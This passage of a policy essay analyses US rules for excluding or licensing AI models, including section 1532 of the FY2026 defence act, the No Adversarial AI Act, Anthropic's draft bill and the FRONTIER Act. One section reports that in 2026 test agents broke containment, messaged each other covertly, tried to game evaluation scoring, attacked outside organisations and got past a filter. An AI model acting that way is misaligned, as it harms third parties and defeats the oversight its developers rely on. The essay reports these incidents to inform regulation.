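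The argument from control is stronger when the developer runs the model than when the user does. If a Pentagon contractor sends its questions to a service that DeepSeek runs in China, DeepSeek can read them and can change the model at any time. DeepSeek can do neither if the contractor downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, but it could still have trained some harmful behaviour into the model before publishing it. Tests might find such behaviour, but could miss it if it is well hidden.

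### What section 1532 bans

Section 1532 treats two groups of companies very differently. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, calls the smaller group's products "covered artificial intelligence". The term applies to any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, and any "successor" to that AI. It also applies to AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20 per cent. The Secretary of Defense must exclude all such AI from the department's systems and devices.

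If High Flyer bought 20 per cent of Larkfield, the ban would cover Larkfield's models, however well they performed. A much smaller investment might have the same result, because High Flyer would arguably be funding the company. The 20 per cent threshold may therefore matter less than it seems.

The larger group consists of "covered artificial intelligence companies". A company that produces or provides AI models or applications belongs to it if it meets any one of these conditions:

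- it appears on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list;
- it has its legal home in a covered nation, which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- the Secretary determines that a covered nation owns, controls or influences it and that nothing has been done to mitigate this.

The law requires the Secretary to "consider issuing" guidance that would remove any of these companies' AI that the Secretary finds to be a risk to national security. It does not ban the AI itself, and the Secretary could comply by considering the guidance and then deciding not to issue it.

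Experienced readers have missed this difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting AI from the four covered nations generally. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, from the law firm Freshfields, also treats the larger group as part of the ban. If congressional researchers and defence lawyers can misread the section, so can a small contractor. The claim that lists are clear holds for the two names in section 1532 but is doubtful for the broader classes described alongside them.

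Pentagon contractors also may not use covered AI to perform their contracts, and any guidance the Secretary issues on the larger group will bind them in the same way. The ban applies only to work on the contract, so an engineering firm could use DeepSeek's model to design a shopping centre but not a barracks for the Pentagon. The section leaves Americans free to use the model outside defence and intelligence work.

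Freshfields expects the government to make companies, including subcontractors and suppliers further down the chain, certify that they comply. A false certificate could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that deceive it. To sign honestly, a contractor would need to know whether High Flyer had funded or supported each of its AI suppliers, which takes a good deal more work than checking each supplier's name.

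The Secretary can waive the ban case by case. The permitted grounds are:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities;
- mission-critical functions.

Some waiver power is necessary, since the Pentagon could hardly study a rival's models without running them. But the last two grounds for a waiver are broad enough to cover much of what an army does. The Secretary must also take steps to reduce the risks of a waiver, but he decides which steps are necessary.

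Section 1532 names DeepSeek in the statute, so the company can come off the list only if Congress amends the law, and no test result or change of ownership would oblige Congress to do so. Congress used the same method in 2018 against Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and Freshfields treats that ban as the model for the new one. Section 6604 of the same 2026 act extends the treatment of DeepSeek to the intelligence agencies, whose director must write guidelines for removing its AI from their systems.

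### Assessment in the next section of the act

Section 1533 focuses on assessing models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Pentagon had to set up a team by June 2026, under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard framework. The framework must cover how well models should perform, how developers should document their work, how to test models and how long a validation should last. It must also include security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The department may reuse other agencies' assessments, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests for each agency.

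The Secretary must then assess every "major" AI system in the department. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's other functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing do not count. The Secretary is to assess riskier uses in more depth, so a model that drafts routine letters should get less scrutiny than one that helps plan an attack.

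This resembles positive qualification, but the section lets the Pentagon set the passing standard and decide what happens to a system that does badly. It orders the team to develop processes for approving uses but does not require removal, whereas section 1532 requires removal without any assessment.

The two sections do not conflict, because they cover different risks. A model from a trusted American company may be too unreliable for a hospital ship, and a rival government may control the company that makes a very reliable model. A buyer concerned about both reliability and foreign control needs both rules. The Pentagon can apply both because it's only choosing its own suppliers. Excluding a company from the whole American market on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

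### The No Adversarial AI Act

The bipartisan *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would extend the idea from the Pentagon to the whole executive branch. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced it in June 2025, and Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a House version the same day. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in a release quoted by MeriTalk that "we are in a new Cold War".

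Under the Senate text, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, would have 60 days to compile a list of AI that a foreign adversary had produced or developed. The White House budget office would have to publish the list within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The council would then have to update it at least every 180 days, so officials would have to keep looking for new entries, which section 1532 does not require.

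A listing would have a milder effect than the bill's title suggests, because the head of each agency would only have to "review and consider" excluding the listed AI. MeriTalk described the House version as a bar on such AI unless Congress and the budget office approved, but the Senate text requires only that the agency notify both in writing when it makes an exception. The grounds for exceptions, which are close to those in section 1532, are research, evaluation and testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and avoiding harm to mission-critical functions.

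To get a product off the list, its owner must certify that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, and must submit supporting information. The council must review this and then certify the same thing itself. Even then, the council "may" remove the product but doesn't have to, and the bill sets no deadline for a decision.

Suppose the council lists Larkfield's model because it wrongly believes that a Chinese fund owns a quarter of the company through a chain of intermediaries. The bill does not specify how much evidence the council needs to list a product, or require it to hear from the owner first. Larkfield would then carry the burden of proof, just as it would under positive qualification. It would have to trace its investors and prove that the fund was not among them. If the records were incomplete and the council could not decide, the model would stay on the list.

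Still, only the owners of listed products would face this burden. The question is also much narrower than whether a model is safe, and a company can often answer it with share registers and contracts. But a Chinese developer could never get off the list by showing that its model is exceptionally safe, whereas it could at least apply under a qualification rule based on safety alone.

The bill also has a drafting gap. Its definitions use "foreign adversary" for any of the four covered nations and "foreign adversary entity" for companies based in those nations or at least 20 per cent owned from them, but the provisions on listing and delisting mention only a foreign adversary. A privately owned Chinese firm could argue that it, rather than the Chinese state, developed its model. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend to allow that argument, and the definitions formally apply only to the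 provisions on agencies, but Congress should still fix the wording.

The No Adversarial AI Act may not pass in this Congress. In June 2026 the House version was still in committee, according to wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), and so was the Senate version, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2177 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

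The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is a likelier route for new exclusions. The House passed its version in July 2026, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by then (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two versions. The Senate version would gather the existing restrictions on buying from covered countries into one place in the US Code, which should make them easier to follow. It would also require companies that enter certain defence contracts to disclose their operations related to China. Both versions would have the Pentagon check its suppliers for investment from hostile countries. These provisions would give officials some of the ownership information that an exclusion list depends on.

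The final bill was still unsettled at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding such restrictions.

### Delay and diplomacy

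Washington keeps several lists of foreign companies, and a firm can be on one while another branch of government does business with it.

| List | Who decides | What a listing does |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments approves names; Commerce publishes them | American firms need a licence to supply the company, and officials will probably refuse it |
| 1260H list | The Pentagon | The company cannot win defence contracts and suffers some damage to its reputation |
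| Section 1532 | Congress | The Pentagon and its contractors must stop using the company's AI in defence work |
| No Adversarial AI Act (not yet law) | The Federal Acquisition Security Council | Agencies must consider excluding the product |

A list works only if officials add the right names to it, and DeepSeek's case is discouraging. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List the year before, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce had published none of the names. At least 75 of the companies awaiting publication were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

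People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay occurred because Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The Commerce Department did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay.

Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, show how unusual this was. From 2018 to 2024 the department added names every 35 days on average, but by 26 June 2026 it had added none for eight months. The pause lasted until 23 November, when the department listed Megaspeed and the six other firms, all in Southeast Asia, but not DeepSeek. The government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and acted only after newspaper reports had turned the case into a scandal.

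The Pentagon published a new version of its list in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* cites a Bloomberg report that a senior White House official had called immediately after publication. In June the department published a version with 188 companies, up from about 130 the year before. It included Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models.

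The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba and Baidu because they are affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the country's technology sector. Both companies deny any military role, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). Affiliation with the ministry that regulates a company's industry is fairly weak evidence of military work. The Pentagon answers that Chinese policy requires private companies to cooperate with the armed forces, but that would be a reason to list almost any large Chinese company.

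The lists can also contradict other policies and make it hard to tell whether the US government regards a listed company as a military threat. Licensing records show that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 150,000 advanced chips to Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list since 2025, and another 75,000 to Alibaba, which joined the list in June 2026. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending that type of chip to China.

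Supporters of lists can reply that Congress does not have to wait for the Commerce Department. When Reuters reported the delay, section 1532's requirement that the Pentagon remove DeepSeek's AI had been in force for five months, regardless of what the president wanted from Beijing. Congress can also set deadlines for updates, as the No Adversarial AI Act would. Relying on Congress is reasonable for a famous company like DeepSeek, but not for the many small firms that Congress has never heard of. Deadlines can force officials to publish an update, but not to include a company that is awkward to name.

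Politics can also distort a qualification regime. An agency could approve a foreign country's developers too easily to please its government, or delay a company's application to punish it. When officials fail to act, a list lets dangerous companies stay in the market, whereas a qualification regime keeps harmless ones out. Lists can also cause problems for domestic companies. The Pentagon, for example, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

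### New names and copied weights

A company on a list can change its name. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology Company, which went onto the Entity List in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. It renamed itself in 2022 and again in 2024, each time choosing a name that seemed unrelated to the old one, and officials had to amend the entry both times. Philip Luck, a supply chain researcher, told Reuters the list was like the arcade game whack-a-mole.

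The usual remedy for evasion through affiliates is to list whatever the company controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any business at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Koren and Spicher report an estimate that this covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in October the department suspended the rule for a year. As written, Section 1532 goes further by covering successors and anything that High Flyer funds or supports, so DeepSeek could not escape exclusion simply by reopening under another name.

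Rules about control make a list harder to evade, but officials then have to find out who controls whom. The US government spent more than a year investigating who owned Megaspeed, even with subpoenas and customs records, which a contractor choosing a chatbot doesn't have. As the definition of control broadens, the list loses more of its original appeal, which was that anyone could look up a name.

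Open weights are a harder problem, because other companies can modify and sell a model without its developer's involvement. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. Suppose Larkfield, an American company with American investors, downloads one, trains it further on American legal documents and sells it as Larkfield Counsel. Larkfield is not on any exclusion list, and a defence contractor that bought Larkfield Counsel would see no sign that it was based on a Chinese model unless Larkfield disclosed it.

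Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, so it covers an unmodified copy of DeepSeek's model no matter who runs it or where. Larkfield Counsel might count as a "successor" to that model, but the act does not define the word, and Freshfields warns that it raises complex questions. It is unclear how much further training would make the model Larkfield's own. A new model that Larkfield had trained from scratch on answers from DeepSeek's model would be even harder to classify, because it would contain none of DeepSeek's weights but might behave like DeepSeek's model in some ways.

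Such copying also happens in the other direction. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had illicitly extracted capabilities from Claude to improve their own models, and OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too. If so, DeepSeek's models got some of their capabilities from models developed in California. A model's nationality is becoming less useful to consider than its developer's.

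A supporter of lists could say that the Larkfield Counsel case is less worrying than it looks. DeepSeek would not receive the contractor's questions, and couldn't alter the model after Larkfield had downloaded it, so a list would still have blocked the most direct forms of hostile control. The government could also require sellers to disclose which model they had started from, with penalties for lying. Both points seem right, but they don't remove the danger of behaviour hidden in the original weights. To find that behaviour, someone would have to test the model, which is the expense a list was supposed to avoid.

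### Intrusions by trusted developers' models

Exclusion lists also leave out companies that nobody thinks of as hostile. In 2026, some of the most serious incidents came from these companies and happened during their own tests.

In July, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably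 responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up wrongly. Some incidents dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

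No plausible exclusion list would have stopped any of these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with no hostile owner, so officials had no such reason to ban them beforehand.

A licence required only for release would probably not have stopped it either, because the intrusions took place during evaluations and training, where such a licence does not apply. If a regulator had already examined one of the models for an earlier release, it might have noticed a tendency to break out of tests. But the regulator would have had to run the same sort of test to find this, with the same risk of an escape, and a badly run examination could have caused the attack on Hugging Face.

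A licence that covered training and testing would have had a better chance. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer has to show before training begins that everything touching the model is secure, and officials watch some of the experiments. The officials could have insisted on proper isolation and checked that it worked, though they might also have missed the same faults that OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers did.

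The best defence of exclusion lists is that they were never meant to prevent accidents. The American government can inspect OpenAI, question its executives under oath and take it to court. It can do very little of this to a company in Hangzhou, so it makes sense to exclude that company and use ordinary regulation at home. I find this a persuasive reason to have a list, but it also implies that a list cannot be the only rule.

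Ordinary regulation would also have to cover the developers' laboratories. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents, including those that arise in development and testing. But the programme would cover AI systems across the Defense Department, so it would probably not apply to an attack that began in a private company's own evaluation, as the one on Hugging Face did.

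## The case for open entry with a power to stop

Under open entry, Larkfield could sell its model today. If Larkfield were large enough, it would have to publish how it tests for dangers, report serious incidents and let outsiders examine its models. Supporters hope these duties would expose failures like the attack on Hugging Face early, without making every developer wait for permission.

### Learning first, regulating later

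The main argument is that nobody can write good entry criteria for a technology before seeing how it goes wrong. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. It also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is also a reason not to wait too long. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, which would produce evidence for more precise rules later.

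The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support. A regulator drawing up requirements in 2024 would probably have asked about biological weapons, but is unlikely to have asked whether supposedly isolated agents could find a way to message one another. However, OpenAI learned that they could from its own evaluation, which a regime that licensed only sales would also have allowed. To justify selling a model before anyone approves it, supporters need examples of things that can be learned only from wider use. There are some, because outsiders try things that a company's own testers do not, as Amazon's researchers did with one of Anthropic's new models in June.

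*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but acting too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives government bodies a way to check. Singer and colleagues expect stronger measures to follow. The argument from learning therefore supports starting with open entry, but it weakens as evidence accumulates. Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough, because "now the risks are clearly here".

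Supporters also point to the harm that delay can do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company announcement with the same title as Amodei's essay, says that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A hospital that runs faulty software is safer the sooner someone with good intentions finds the fault. If such a model spent 11 months under review, as a typical new drug does, the faults would remain for 11 months longer, and nobody would know how much harm the delay had done. The public blames officials for approving a dangerous product but seldom for delaying a useful one, so officials have reason to be slow.

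This argument is weaker for a model that finds vulnerabilities than for most others, since attackers can use the model too. Amodei complains about delay mainly in medicine, where a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. He worries that this system will delay what AI helps invent, but he explicitly does not extend the worry to AI models themselves.

The third argument is that a court can check officials. Officials who must persuade a judge need evidence, while those who can refuse a licence may do so out of dislike for the applicant. Anthropic has particular reason to care about this check. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock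 of the Institute for Law & AI wants a stricter law than Anthropic's draft. But in comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he conceded that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken a shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch with it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic showed it to a few congressional offices. It turns parts of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released in June, into legislative language.

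The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also meet a revenue or spending test. Larkfield, with no revenue and a modest budget, would not be covered. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, a test based on capability may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

A covered developer would have to hire outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and regularly examine the company and its models. The developer could pay them, but the fee could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. According to CNA, those 72 hours run from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator that found a danger in the first week of a six-week review could apparently wait until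 the end to report it.

The quality of the evaluators matters a great deal under open entry because the government has no application file to consult. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of this problem in its framework, calling it "evaluator shopping", and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The company says it is still considering how to prevent the problem.

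The power to block a model is narrow. Commerce would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, Hashim reports, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, since the danger is the subject of the case, but the wording favours the developer.

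Anthropic took the harm levels from California law, where they help define the risks that a developer must assess and disclose. In the draft, they determine when the government may intervene, so a high threshold does much more damage there. The word "imminent" may be an even greater obstacle to intervention. Suppose every evaluator agreed that a model had a one in ten chance of helping someone start an epidemic within five years. Most people would want to stop the model, but a judge could reasonably find that the epidemic was not imminent.

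Anthropic adjusted its proposal after the summer's incidents. Under the draft, a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and companies would have to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made both points in a reply to critics that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

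It is less clear how much protection the judge would give a developer. The draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace the government's national security powers or its export controls. If he is right, officials could use export controls against a model without going to a judge, as they did in June, and the court would constrain only officials who chose to use the new law.

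Hashim's strongest criticism is that the draft could not adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override the main state laws on frontier AI. If open entry is meant to let regulators learn from experience, they need a way to act on what they learn, but under this draft only Congress could change the rules. Anthropic has since promised revisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

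### Amodei's agency and the burden of proof

In June Amodei had seemed to want something much tougher. In his essay he compares AI models to aircraft and argues that regulation should follow the Federal Aviation Administration's approach. He says models should have to undergo testing and auditing, and the government should block or reverse their release "if they do not meet high standards of safety". Read literally, that is positive qualification, because a model that nobody has shown to be safe has not met the standard.

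The essay's specific proposals are milder. Third parties would have to test large models, and the government could block one "if it is determined, in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". This shifts the burden to the government, which would have to find that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Amodei does not say what should happen if the assessment is inconclusive, and his answer would show which rule he wants.

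Anthropic's framework, released alongside the essay, includes an option that lets an agency act without proving any danger if a developer has not completed the required evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. If the evaluation was adequate, the agency could act only if the evaluation or the developer's own assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework offers court enforcement as an optional safeguard, and the October draft made it compulsory.

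The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July and the draft's main rival, would let the Secretary of Commerce act without first going to court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination.

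| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June | The government | Unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | Unclear |
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency, possibly only through a court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or one that found a significant risk | The model stays in use if the evaluation was adequate |
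| FRONTIER Act, July | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | A provisional order may still be possible |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk above the harm levels, from one of three causes | The model stays in use |

Suppose Larkfield has grown large enough for all four to cover it, and its outside evaluator reports a dangerous cyberattack capability that Larkfield's own tests did not find. The evaluator's report of a significant risk would be grounds for action under the framework. It would only be evidence under the October draft, and Commerce would have to convince a judge that the evaluator was right.

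### Other rules without a gate

Most of the rules that governments have adopted or seriously considered for frontier models also let developers act without qualifying first. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, and a California State Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch". Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require developers to qualify either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, at their core, these laws and their foreign counterparts all have developers write, publish and carry out safety frameworks.

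According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would add regular assessments of the very largest developers by licensed outside organisations, but would not require approval before release. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes and that has no approval step either. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate general-purpose models and have them restricted or withdrawn, but developers do not need its permission to release them. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it does not oblige developers to pass any assessment.

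OpenAI wants to keep to this pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan, published in June, to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Amodei and the leaders who back Hassabis's standards body say they want to go further.

Congress has not chosen an approach since the November elections. Before the elections, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited people involved who said that a bill being prepared by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law, or on whether federal rules should override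 state ones. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress has passed it. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so its sponsors may well reintroduce it. President Trump, who favours "self-policing" by the industry, could veto any bill that passes.

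### When proof comes too late

The obvious objection to open entry is that a disaster may be the first proof that a system is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal in Congress that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, comes close to accepting this. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Officials also acted on Elixir Sulfanilamide only after people had died.

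Supporters reply that smaller incidents usually come before disasters, and that a government told about those incidents can act in time. Reporting rules have become stricter for this reason. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in the Great American AI Act. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four definitions of such an incident don't require harm, so in those cases a developer could not wait to see whether anyone was hurt before reporting.

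The attack on Hugging Face is a fair test of this reply. If OpenAI had been required to report the attack within 72 hours of tracing it to its own agents, the report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended and a week after Hugging Face made it public. A report could have helped officials prevent a second attack but not the first. Anthropic disclosed some of its models' intrusions months after they happened. A reporting deadline does little good if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

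Officials also probably could not have acted on such a report under Anthropic's draft. Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge that agents which had broken into one company were about to cause a catastrophe. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the government would have had no earlier catastrophe to cite. Mowshowitz goes too far, however, in arguing that the attack would have triggered nothing because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. By Cimino's account the company would have had to report the breach, and the test for blocking a model concerns what it may do next.

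An emergency order deals with this better than an ordinary lawsuit. Cimino compares the draft to workplace safety law, under which the government goes to court over an urgent danger. Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas an AI catastrophe might be impossible to undo, and that even workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Anthropic's framework allows for similar emergency measures by an agency, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

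That seems the best form of open entry. Officials could stop Larkfield's model within hours on preliminary evidence, and would then have perhaps two weeks to prove their case. If they were wrong, Larkfield would lose two weeks of sales, much less than it would lose during an 11-month review. The government would still bear the burden of proof, but the model would not be in use while the court decided.

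Even this depends on a warning that officials can recognise. Cyberattacks may provide one, because a model that can do great damage will probably do minor damage first. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, there may be no sign of it until the weapon exists. Once Larkfield has published a model's weights, no court can retrieve them. For these dangers the evidence has to come from tests before release, and open entry allows a developer to release its model even if the tests are inconclusive.

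## Who must prove what, and how strongly

People on every side of this debate want more testing. They disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, as they often are.

In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected to some people's willingness to treat a language model as safe if testers found no evidence of danger. Some thought a company should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals, which later became METR, had found nothing wrong. Akash wanted developers to have to give evidence that their models were safe, and wanted a government or government-approved body to review it.

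Akash's first reason was that the possible losses far exceed the possible gains. In the worst case, a dangerous model could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, while holding back a safe one delays its benefits by a few years or decades. The second was that testers may miss the danger, particularly if the model hides it. The third was that developers have more money, more expertise and better access to their models than outside testers do.

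The first two reasons will mostly persuade people who already think a catastrophe is plausible. The third should appeal more widely, because it concerns who has the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI audits, explains this reason in statistical terms. An auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, so the choice of presumption sets the burden of proof. An employer gains nothing by handing over data if the auditor presumes its hiring system is fair, but has good reason to do so if the auditor presumes it is biased.

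### Do company policies reverse the burden?

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, applies the argument to companies' own rules. The recommendations were aimed at the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, shortly after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. Miotti argues that this reverses the usual burden of proof in high-risk industries, which falls on the developer or manufacturer, as Wasil and colleagues also note. The company may continue until auditors have clear evidence that a model is already dangerous, which is too late if the danger is human extinction.

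Miotti adds that the tests are inadequate, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or of the situations in which they might appear. This is true, but a developer that had to show safety would rely on many of the same tests, so its evidence would have the same gaps.

A defender of these policies replied in a forum discussion that making a company check its own models already puts the burden on it. But the duty to produce evidence is separate from the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. The early policies clearly gave companies the duty. Who bore the risk depends on what a company did when it could not tell whether its model was dangerous.

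Anthropic's experience does not quite fit Miotti's account. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post by the employee who led the policy's latest rewrite, reports that the company switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. These were meant to protect against theft of the model and against users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic switched them on because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Because doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards, the company bore the burden of proof in this case.

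The post calls this situation, in which nobody can show that the risk is low or that it is high, a "grey zone", and predicts that AI companies will be in it for a long time. If Larkfield's model were in the grey zone, a rule requiring proof of low risk would keep it off the market for as long as it stayed there. Under open entry, Larkfield could sell it with no extra protection. Anthropic took a middle course and kept selling its model with stronger safeguards. A regulator could do the same when results are inconclusive by attaching conditions to a certificate instead of refusing it.

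However, a burden of proof means less when the company that bears it also judges whether it has been met. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed certain higher thresholds. The post's author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though the author does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. An outside judge would at least make the final decision, though the company would still face that pressure when writing its own reports.

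The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain capabilities. Ideally, third parties would decide which arguments were adequate. This is close to positive qualification. Yet Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, puts the burden of proof on the government. Perhaps Anthropic sees the recommendation as the ideal and the bill as something Congress might pass.

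### Would a duty to prove safety amount to a ban?

Some readers of Akash's post thought no developer could meet its demand. One commenter argued that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so a law requiring one would ban AI development if officials enforced it as written. If they enforced it loosely, the commenter expected bad substitutes for such a proof. Developers might have to submit a six-thousand-page "proof" that only companies with large compliance departments could produce, or prove something narrow, such as that a model will never output a racial slur, which is little evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

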